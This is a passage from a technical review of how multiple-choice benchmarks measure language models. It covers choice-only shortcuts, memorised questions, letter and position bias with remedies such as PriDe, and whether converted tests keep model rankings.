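A classifier trained on a benchmark has seen many of its correct answers and can learn what they have in common. An ordinary model usually hasn't had this training. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the MMLU-Pro options, it scored 23% without training, compared with 41% with training. Even 23% is more than twice the score expected from random guessing, but a model that can also see the question may not need the clues in the options.

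Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this by pairing questions that share the same options but have different answers. For example, two questions both offer "the sun" and "the rain", but the first is correct for one question and the second for the other. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right. The test's 820 questions came from six collections of commonsense and science questions.

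Models that owed their high scores to choice-only shortcuts should have fallen in the ranking, but none of the twelve fell far. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This is good evidence that no model relied on shortcuts much more than the others, but weaker evidence that the models didn't use them at all, because shortcuts that raised every score by a similar amount would leave the ranking unchanged. The result is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier and to questions with two options.

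Newer models still do better than chance when they can't see the question. In their 2025 study of reasoning, Balepur and colleagues gave twelve models only the answer options for 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first significantly improved their accuracy without the question in only 15 of 36 comparisons.

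The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations on ARC. Some relied on superficial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%.

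Finding the right option by working out the missing question takes subject knowledge, so it is less troubling than picking the longest option. But a model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer. The explanations passed three checks, including whether they mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but the researchers treat them only as soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer from the options alone and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly but their guess doesn't match the real question. On TruthfulQA, this criterion reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The share was 34% on GoldenSwag and 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Removing the items with shortcuts from all twelve audited benchmarks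 didn't change the ranking of ten models.

The drop on TruthfulQA probably overstates how harmless the clues are. A model that has memorized a question from its training data will also guess it correctly, and the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The model that judges whether two questions match is also imperfect, and its agreement with human verdicts has a kappa of only 0.61. Still, the unchanged ranking agrees with the 2024 result and extends it to much newer models. It is uncertain how much clues raise the scores themselves, especially on converted tests, which may contain more clues.

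### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Another way to find out how much of a score comes from knowledge is to ask about something made up, which nobody can already know. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), a physician invented an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote exam questions from it. This produced 488 four-option questions in English and French.

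Fourteen models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 63.8%. Someone who knew about half of the material and guessed the rest would get a similar score. Two physicians each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions, about what they would get by guessing.

The models must have used something in the wording of the questions or the options. Griot and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V3 with and without the question text and read samples of its reasoning. They conclude that models often used superficial clues, test-taking strategies and invented explanations. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than half of the questions and was also one of the models tested, so it may have recognised its own way of writing a correct answer.

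The physicians also rated the quality of the questions, with average scores of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7. Expert reviewers can therefore approve machine-written questions without noticing clues that models can use. But the fourteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and the 63.8% may not apply to current models or to questions that people wrote.

### Longer options, missing answers and true-or-false questions

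Researchers can also add clues on purpose to test whether a model follows them when the question is shown. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen options without adding helpful information, for example by changing "Paris" to "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They checked 100 rewritten items by hand and found a problem in one. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

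| Model | Original options | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

All seven models in the study moved in the same direction, so they used option length even though they could see the question. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o than for the smallest model. It may be smaller still in today's models, but Zhao and colleagues tested no reasoning models. An editor who converts a benchmark can avoid this effect by keeping the options similar in length.

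A correct choice also doesn't show that the model would reject the other options. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on MMLU and MedMCQA questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. They showed the model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. On the medical questions, GPT-4o accepted 88.7% of the correct options and rejected 80.2% of the wrong ones. If its errors were independent, it would reject all three wrong options on only about half of the questions. Llama 3 70B rejected only 42.3% of the wrong options.

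Wang and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose it on 60.1% of the medical questions and Llama 3 70B on 24.9%, although both had answered all of these questions correctly before the change. Worked examples in which "None of the above" was correct raised GPT-4o's figure to 67.5%. The models apparently compared the options and chose the best one, even when it was wrong. This is a reasonable strategy on an exam that guarantees a right answer, but there is no such guarantee when a doctor asks an open question.

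Zhao and colleagues paired true-or-false questions, one with a true statement and one with a false one, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, as it does with four options, which made the two formats comparable. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.7% to 59.5%.

Chandak and colleagues later ran a stricter test on Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. The models judged each MMLU-Pro option separately and got credit only if they accepted the correct one and rejected all the others. They scored far below their multiple-choice scores and close to their free-text scores, which reached about 60% for the largest model. The gap between choosing an option and judging it alone thus persists in reasoning models, at least up to 32 billion parameters. The nearest newer evidence on "None of the above" comes from Raman and colleagues, who found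 that a similar option reduced how much reasoning models gained from seeing the list of options.

### Rebuilding the question: memory or inference?

A model may also do well because it has seen the question before. The medical benchmarks in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study are public and widely copied online, so to check for this, the researchers showed the model only the options and asked it to write a question testing the same knowledge as the hidden original. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the two questions matched.

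Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the 2,576 questions and GPT-5.6 Luna rebuilt 25.9%. The lowest rate among the twelve models was 9.3%. The researchers tested the judge on 120 pairs of a question and its paraphrase and on 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. It accepted 119 of the paraphrases and rejected all of the mismatches. The mismatches were random, so they don't show how well the judge handles a question on the right topic that asks for something slightly different.

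A model that reconstructs a question from its options may have memorised the item or inferred it. The options hypokalaemia, hyperkalaemia, hypernatraemia and hypercalcaemia make it obvious that the question is about an electrolyte disturbance. They don't mention spironolactone, so a model that names the drug may have memorised the item. But high potassium is a well-known effect of spironolactone, so a model could also infer the question from general pharmacology. A failed attempt is just as ambiguous, because the item may have been in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it from the options.

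The models with higher multiple-choice accuracy also rebuilt more questions (correlation 0.87). They may have memorised more, or they may be better at inferring the question. Questions written after a model's training can help separate the two explanations, since a model can rebuild them only by inference. Nananukul and Kejriwal include a control with newly written questions in their supplement, but they still treat reconstruction as an indirect sign of memory.

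Whichever explanation is right, it accounts for little of the overall score. Models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could rebuild than on the rest. No model rebuilt more than 26.8% of the questions, so leaving those out would lower the average multiple-choice score by at most two points. When models answered in free text, without the options, the difference was 14.5 points, so the average score would fall by at most four. Part of each difference probably arises because questions that are easier to answer are also easier to rebuild.

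Memorised questions are an unlikely cause of the 31-point format gap, because familiarity was associated with a larger advantage in free text than in multiple choice. Memory could still play some part, since a model might recognise the correct option when given the full item even if it couldn't reconstruct the question from the options.

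## Do models favour particular letters or positions?

The letter beside an option can affect a model's choice, even though it carries no information about the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. With the options in the order heat, light, solar, electrical, the model correctly answered A. When the tester rotated the options so that "heat" moved to B, C and then D, it still answered A each time and was wrong.

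Yet the model also favoured the correct answer, "heat", though less strongly than it favoured A. In the three rotated versions, "heat" received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability on the four letters, and whichever option stood at A received the rest.

This is selection bias, a preference for certain options whatever they say. A preference for the letter itself is called token bias, and a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, is called position bias. Since A normally comes first and D last, a tester has to break that link to tell the two apart. There are three ways to rearrange the list:

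- Moving the texts and leaving the letters in order changes each text's letter and place together. This reveals a bias but not its type.
- Moving the letters and leaving the texts in order keeps each text in its place, so if the model switches to another text, the letters are responsible.
- Moving whole lines, each text with its letter, changes only the places, so a switch points to position bias.

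Suppose the lines of the spironolactone item are labelled C, A, D, B from top to bottom. A model that favours the letter A when guessing will pick the second line, while one that favours the first position will still pick the first. The tester can also remove the letters and ask for the text of the chosen option, which leaves only position bias.

### Measuring the bias

The usual measure comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. It starts from the recall of each letter, which for A is the share of items with A as the correct answer on which the model picks A. The measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of these recalls:

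RStd = √[ (1/K) Σ (recall of letter i − mean recall)² ]

A model that does equally well on every letter has an RStd of 0. Counting how often a model picks each letter is less reliable, since a model may pick A often only because A is often correct.

Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the items. On the rest, it picks A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each. When A is correct, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. When another letter is correct, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. Its RStd is 10.4 percentage points, and its overall score depends on the answer key:

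| Answer key | Score |
|---|---|
| Each letter correct in 25% of items | 70.0% |
| A correct in 40%, each other letter in 20% | 73.6% |
| A always correct | 88.0% |
| D always correct | 64.0% |

A model with the same knowledge but no letter preference would score 70% with any of these keys, so a balanced key hides the bias in the average score. The biased model still makes more errors than the unbiased one when B, C or D is correct, but lucky guesses offset them when A is correct. The bias only redistributes blind guesses in this example, but in the radiator item it overrode partial knowledge, and a balanced key cannot restore the points lost that way.

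A stable average after a reshuffle is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. Yang and colleagues shuffled the options in six clinical benchmarks, and the average accuracy of the two models they tested changed by less than one point. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions went from 42.2% to 41.9% after a reshuffle. But 29.9% of the correct answers became wrong and 21.3% of the wrong ones became correct, so about a quarter of the questions were scored differently. The paper attributes these changes to ordinary noise in the model's decisions rather than to a favourite letter, so testers should check the recall of each letter as well as the number of changed answers.

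RStd is noisy on small benchmarks. With 200 items, each letter is correct only about 50 times, and an unbiased model that scores 70% would typically have an RStd of about five points by chance.

### Is it the letter or the place?

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them early Llama, Vicuna and Falcon models. Llama 30B, which showed one of the largest effects, scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when every one was at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answer at C (74.2%) and worst with it at D (60.9%).

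Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters and then removed them to find the cause of the bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias on MMLU, measured by RStd, was 5.5 with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that the main cause was token bias, a preference for particular letters. Position bias varied from model to model. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and removing the letters slightly increased the bias of two Llama 2 models on two of the three benchmarks.

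Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (*When Benchmarks are Targets*, 2024) repeated the shuffling test on eleven models and found it inconclusive, because the change in bias varied widely between models. They then replaced the letters with rare characters that have no natural order, and shuffled either the characters or the answer texts. The bias changed unpredictably in both cases, and they could not determine how much each kind of bias contributed. The second test used only roughly 300 questions from three MMLU subjects, so some of the unpredictability may be noise.

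Their objection to the shuffling test doesn't affect the result without letters. But removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the chosen option, and the open models were scored on the probability of each option's text. The drop in bias could come from this change as well as from the missing letters. Letter bias and position bias probably both exist, in proportions that depend on the model. A tester who only wants a fair score doesn't need to separate them, because rotating the option texts counteracts both.

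### How large is the bias in recent models?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models on MMLU. They put every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy. The table gives this difference in percentage points. In the reasoning columns, the prompt asked the model to think step by step, but no model ran in a dedicated reasoning mode.

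| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

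When prompts had no worked examples, asking for reasoning cut the average spread from 8.0 points to 3.5, but GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model was more biased than the rest, but when the models answered directly, Qwen3 235B and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 both had larger spreads than Qwen3 8B.

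The bias was often larger in other languages than in English, even with reasoning. GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points in Chinese, Qwen3 32B's was 29.5 in Arabic and Qwen3 30B's was 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's spread stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. Because the bias can vary this much by language, a team with a German or Japanese medical benchmark can't rely on a check done in English.

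Li and colleagues describe models in a dedicated reasoning mode as almost immune, but they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in that mode. The spread shrank for V3.2 and was already small for V4.

The spread can shrink even when the preference is just as strong. The model in the worked example answers 60% of the items without guessing and has a spread of 24 points. If reasoning raised that share to 85% and the model kept guessing as before, the spread would fall to 9 points. When a model guesses on only 10% of a benchmark, guessing can't produce a spread of more than 10 points, even if every guess is A. MMLU is easy for current models, so the same models could show a larger spread on a harder specialist test.

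Some evidence suggests that they do. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports the highest scores when the correct answer always came first. *Medmarks* ran almost all its multiple-choice medical benchmarks with the options in three different orders. The order tended to affect smaller models more, but Grok 4's score on one benchmark, M-ARC, varied more with the order than with random sampling.

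Reasoning may also help less when there is no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose the options they preferred. Asking them to explain their reasoning first increased the estimated position bias in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, where zero means no bias, and for Qwen3 8B it also changed direction.

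### Which option do models prefer?

Models do not all favour the same letter or position. Li and colleagues found that models generally did best when the correct answer came first. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored 66.4% on MMLU when every correct answer was at A and 23.4% when every correct answer was at D, but the chat version of Llama 2 13B did best at C, with 71.8%.

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D. The test doesn't show whether these models avoid the letter or the last position. With the original answer key, which was roughly balanced, each model scored very close to its average over the four positions, as the worked example predicts.

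A model's apparent aversion to D can come partly from the questions. Options such as "all of the above" usually come last and may be harder to judge. *A, B, C, or Stable?* found 41 questions whose correct answer refers to other options, and in 37 of them that answer was D. Without these questions, a GPT model's accuracy on questions with D as the correct answer rose from 77.4% to 82.6%. Such options also stop making sense when a tester moves them, so an editor should rewrite them before the options are shuffled.

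### Bias that comes from the prompt

Worked examples can create a preference the model didn't have before. In *ABCD: All Biases Come Disguised*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested this with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each had four random options, one marked correct at random, so every model should have scored about 25%.

The 13 open models scored about 25% when the marked answers were spread over the four letters. When Nowak and colleagues put the marked answer under the same letter in all five worked examples and in the test question, some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3 8B followed the pattern without mentioning it.

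No sensible tester would use a set-up this extreme, with five examples that all have the answer C. But a milder imbalance might explain some of the large spreads with five examples in the table above. Testers can easily guard against this by varying the correct letter in the examples and using the same examples for every model.

### Remedies and what they cost

Balancing the answer key costs nothing, but it evens out the effect of the bias only on average. Telling the model to ignore the order doesn't seem to work. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

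A more thorough remedy is to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the probability the model gives each option's text. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testing every order is rarely practical. For a question with K options, cyclic permutation uses only K orders, each shifted one place from the last, so that every text appears once under every letter. This takes K times as many queries as asking each question once.

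In the radiator item, averaging over the four cyclic orders would give the right answer, "heat". It gets a substantial share of the probability in every order. Each of the other options gets a substantial share only when it is at position A or, at most, also in the original order, where "heat" still had the highest probability.

For a model that returns only text, the tester can take a majority vote over the orders instead. But a vote would fail on the radiator item, because the model chose each of the four texts once. Voting works when the bias determines the answer in only some of the orders. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 test questions. Asking each question in three orders and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on a separate development set from 85.4% to 90.2%. That gain came from two corrected answers, so it is weak evidence of how much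 voting helps in general.

Neutral labels are also a possible remedy for hosted models that return only text, although *GYROval* (2026) calls reordering the only workable one. Nowak and colleagues put a dash in front of every option, have the model write out the full text of its choice, and use a small second model to find the closest listed option. When they timed one model, this took about 3% longer than asking for a letter.

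Replacing the letters cut the variance between answer positions to about a third on average across the 13 models and five real benchmarks. Most of these tests also moved the correct answer in the worked examples, which makes ordinary letters look worse than they would in normal use. The fairest comparison is on GPQA, where the worked examples stayed the same and the variance roughly halved (a standard deviation about 30% lower). On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the average variance hardly changed. On the random-word questions, having the model write out the text reduced the bias more than replacing the letters did.

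### Estimating the bias and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), a method that needs less computation. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is the product of a fixed preference for that letter, called the prior, and the probability the model gives the text beside it.

The tester first takes a small sample of items, say 5%, and runs each in all K cyclic orders. For each item, the prior of letter d is

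prior(d) ∝ exp[ (1/K) Σ log P(d | question, order) ]

where the sum runs over the K orders and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Over these orders, each letter stands beside every text once. The texts therefore contribute the same amount to every letter's sum and cancel out, leaving only the preference for the letter. The calculation doesn't use the answer key.

The tester averages the priors over the sample and runs each remaining item once, in its original order. The corrected probability of an option is

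P(option) ∝ P(its letter) / prior(its letter)

Suppose the average prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter. On the spironolactone item, the model gives A 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10, so it would wrongly choose A, hypokalaemia. Dividing by the priors gives 1.00, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.50. B, hyperkalaemia, now has the highest value, and the model is marked correct.

The table compares the costs for a benchmark of 1,000 four-option items.

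| Remedy | Model runs | Needs probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced key | 1,000 | No |
| Neutral labels, answer written out | 1,000 | No |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1,150 | Yes |
| Majority vote over three orders | 3,000 | No |
| Average over cyclic orders | 4,000 | Yes |
| Average over all orders | 24,000 | Yes |

When few runs were available, PriDe reduced the bias more than using the same number of runs to average part of the benchmark. It mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second choice. Priors from one subject also worked reasonably well in another, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. It is therefore safer for a team to estimate the priors on its own items.

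PriDe assumes that the preference is the same for every item and independent of the options' content, which can only be roughly true. It is also less suited to models that reason before answering. Their reasoning has usually reached an answer before they give a letter, so they put nearly all the probability on that letter, and dividing by the prior would rarely change the result.

None of these remedies guarantees a higher score. *A, B, C, or Stable?* tested a method whose design makes it unaffected by option order. The method raised accuracy in three of eight combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other five. A tester who removes the bias to get a fairer measurement should accept a lower score if that is the result.

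Formatting also affects accuracy, even when the order of the options is controlled. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) rotated the options in questions about images and varied the labels and punctuation in 48 ways, for example "A." or "(a)". GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy on one benchmark still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. Some of the variation in the open models came from how their software splits labels into tokens.

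### Uneven answer keys in machine-written items

Models also favour certain positions for the correct answer when they write questions, which matters if a model writes the whole item in a conversion to multiple choice. Tang, Duan and Cai (*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, 2026) had ten models write four-option questions on school subjects and recorded where each put the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B put it first in 47.9% of its questions, Gemini 3 Pro in 13.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.2%. The Gemini models favoured B and C, and nearly all the models put the correct answer in D too rarely.

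If the model from the worked example took a test where A was the correct answer to 47.9% of the questions, it would score about 75.5% instead of 70%. A model that tends to avoid A would lose points on the same test.

Models still favour certain positions when the options have no letters. When Tang and colleagues asked for options without labels, nine of the ten models put the correct answer first more often, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. Telling the models to balance the answers worked well for larger and reasoning models but less well for small ones. A converter can instead use a few lines of code to assign the positions after the model has written the options.

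## Do converted tests rank models in the same order?

A converted test that inflates every model's score can still be useful if it ranks the models correctly, because many teams only want to know which one to choose. Two statistics measure how closely the converted test's results agree with the original's. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation compares only the rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

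### Evidence that the order survives

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice and free-text scores on GSM8K had an average correlation of 0.859 when models' own wrong answers were used as distractors. A linear fit therefore explains about 74% of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation may come from the free-text test, which marked some answers wrong because of their format.

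The models they tested were easy to rank because their four-option scores ranged widely, from about 25% (chance) to 61.1% for Llama 3 70B Instruct. But four Qwen1.5 models all scored between 50.8% and 53.3%, and each score had a standard deviation of about one point when the distractors and the order of the options changed. Over ten versions of the test, Qwen1.5 72B beat its chat variant by an average of 1.0 point. If the two scores vary independently, a single version of the test would reverse their order about a quarter of the time.

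Hangya and colleagues studied a different use, tracking a model through training. They tested eight base models at several checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. The table shows how free-text scores correlate with two substitutes that take less compute: multiple choice with distractors borrowed from other questions, and the log probability of the correct answer alone. The first column of figures is the Pearson correlation across one model's checkpoints, averaged over the models. The second pools the checkpoints of all the models. The third is the Spearman correlation between model rankings.

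| Benchmark | Substitute | Within a model | Pooled | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Correct answer alone | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | Multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | Correct answer alone | −0.58 | −0.17 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD (reading) | Multiple choice | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD (reading) | Correct answer alone | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
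| HumanEval (code) | Multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HumanEval (code) | Correct answer alone | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

Multiple-choice scores tracked each model's progress fairly well on all four benchmarks. On GSM8K, the correlation is lower when models are pooled than within individual models, because the same multiple-choice score corresponded to different free-text scores in different models.

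Scoring models only by the probability they gave the correct answer failed on TriviaQA and on five of the six programming languages, all but Python. As models got better at writing the answers to trivia questions, the probability they gave to the recorded answers fell. Hangya and colleagues leave this unexplained, but it shows why the wrong options matter. A model can give "Norway" a lower probability than before and still prefer it to every other country. The method did well on GSM8K only because the reference answers include the full working. When they gave just the final number, the correlation within models dropped from 0.81 to 0.13.

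### How many models are in the ranking?

The rankings in the last column rest on very few models, and may cover only five of the eight that the paper says they include. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.04 for a Spearman correlation of 0.90, which fits five models. With eight, the p-value would be about 0.002. The p-values of the pooled correlations also fit about 40 checkpoints, but the eight models have 55 in total. The three Pythia models may be missing from these calculations, since the other five have exactly 40 checkpoints.

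With five models, a Spearman correlation of 0.90 means that one pair of neighbours has changed places, and 0.80 means that two separate pairs have. Of the 120 possible orders, five have a correlation of at least 0.90 with any given order, so a random ranking would reach 0.90 about 4% of the time. Rankings of so few models are unstable, as the results for single programming languages show. With borrowed distractors, the ranking correlation was 1.00 for C++ and −0.30 for Rust.

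Other limits matter as much to anyone testing current models. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and Hangya and colleagues acknowledge that bigger ones may behave differently. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers ranked each model by its average score over all its checkpoints, so half-trained copies count as much as finished ones. They also used continuation scoring, so the study can't show whether letter scoring would give the same order.

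In a side experiment, they compared free-text TriviaQA with MMLU, which has entirely different questions. The correlations were 0.85 within models, 0.94 pooled and 0.90 for the ranking, about as high as with the converted TriviaQA. Much of the agreement must come from general improvement during training, which raises scores on almost any test, so a strong correlation is weak evidence that two formats measure the same ability.

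A substitute test can track one model's training well and still be useless for comparing that model with others. In the same experiment on reading comprehension, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, correlated at 0.79 with free-text SQuAD across the checkpoints of a single model, but the correlation between the two tests' rankings of different models was −0.30.

### Predicting the free-text score

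To estimate the free-text score itself, Hangya and colleagues fitted a straight line to a model's scores in both formats at the three previous checkpoints, then used the line to predict the current free-text score from the current multiple-choice score. The average error was between 2.5 and 5.4 points, depending on the benchmark and the distractors. When they used only the log probability of the correct answer to make the prediction, the average error was 7.1 points on TriviaQA and 66 points on SQuAD.

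With plausible distractors, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.98 on TriviaQA, 0.87 on code and only 0.48 on GSM8K, where most models scored so low that small errors changed the order. These correlations are consistent with a ranking of eight models, but the p-values are not reliable.

Each of these predictions uses free-text scores from the three checkpoints just before it, so a team that predicted every checkpoint this way would still have to run nearly every free-text test. Scores usually change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so repeating the last free-text score might work almost as well, but Hangya and colleagues don't report that comparison. A more useful experiment would fit the line early in training and check how long it continues to predict free-text scores accurately.

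### Evidence that the order changes

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models in both formats on the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions that passed their screening. Without the options, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. On the full MMLU-Pro, which includes questions that depend on their options, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B also fell.

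Several of these shifts are statistically significant by a method that groups models whose scores are too close to tell apart. The paper's charts mark which ones, but its text doesn't give a test result for each model. The models named above are therefore best read as those with the largest shifts, some of which could be due to noise. A model that scores 50% on the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with four or five points on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions.

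The choice of grader is an unlikely cause. Replacing DeepSeek V3 with Llama 4 Scout or the much smaller Qwen3 4B as the answer matcher produced no significant change in the ranking, and no matcher visibly favoured its own answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune their commercial models for conversation, while developers of open models pay more attention to multiple-choice benchmarks. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Some models may also make better use of the options. Raman and colleagues found that models trained to reason are especially good at this, so their scores should fall more than those of other models when the options are removed.

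A poor grader can also get the free-text ranking wrong, in which case the converted test may rank the models more accurately. Zhang, Su and colleagues graded twelve vision-language models on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images, first with the benchmark's own text-matching program and then with GPT-4o. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09. GPT-4o agreed closely with people (0.95), while the program gave one model 32% when its human-corrected score was 88%. Two good graders can give different scores and still produce the same ranking. On a benchmark with longer answers, two versions of GPT-4o ranked the twelve models identically, although one version's scores were consistently 6% higher.

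### Why a high correlation can hide a changed order

The two sets of findings are compatible because a correlation depends on how widely the models differ. The table shows six invented models, and its middle column gives the score each would get with four options if it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer.

| Model | Free text | Expected from guessing | Converted test |
|---|---|---|---|
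| A | 10% | 32.5% | 34% |
| B | 30% | 47.5% | 47% |
| C | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 77.5% | 80% |
| E | 72% | 79.0% | 78% |
| F | 74% | 80.5% | 77% |

The converted test reverses the order of the top three models, even though no converted score is more than 3.5 points from its expected value and the Pearson correlation with free text is 0.99. The weak models produce that high correlation, but a team choosing a model only cares about D, E and F. The Spearman correlation, at 0.77, reflects the reversal more clearly, but adding a few more weak models would raise it too.

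Results from the medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal follow this pattern. The Spearman correlation between the twelve models' published accuracies with and without options is 0.91. The top four models and the last-placed model rank the same in both formats. Without options, MedGemma 27B falls from fifth place to eighth, while GPT-OSS 20B rises from tenth to seventh. MedGemma's 8.7-point lead over GPT-OSS becomes a 1.4-point deficit. MedGemma's very short free-text answers may explain part of its fall.

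The top four models ranked in the same order with and without options, but their scores with options provide almost no evidence for that order. GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash all scored between 88.6% and 89.8% with options, and Nananukul and Kejriwal treat them as indistinguishable. Without options, GPT-5.6 Luna led the second-placed model by 5.2 points and the fourth by 7.0.

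One reason is that about half of the questions no longer separate the models. Of the 3,076 multiple-choice questions across the four benchmarks, all twelve models got the same 1,448 right and the same 107 wrong. Faulty answer keys could change the order of models with such close scores, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 review the 107 questions that every model missed and the 445 on which the top four disagreed. It considered 125 of the keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous, but removing those questions did not change the order of the twelve models.

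### How guessing shrinks a lead

Guessing compresses the differences between models even when it doesn't reorder them. Rearranging the guessing formula shows by how much:

p + (1 − p)/K = 1/K + p(1 − 1/K)

If one model knows a share p of the answers and another knows p − d, subtracting the second score from the first leaves

expected lead with options = d(1 − 1/K)

Guessing alone shrinks the lead of one model over another but keeps their expected order. A 10-point lead in free text becomes 5 points with two options, 7.5 with four and 9 with ten, so other effects can reverse the order more easily.

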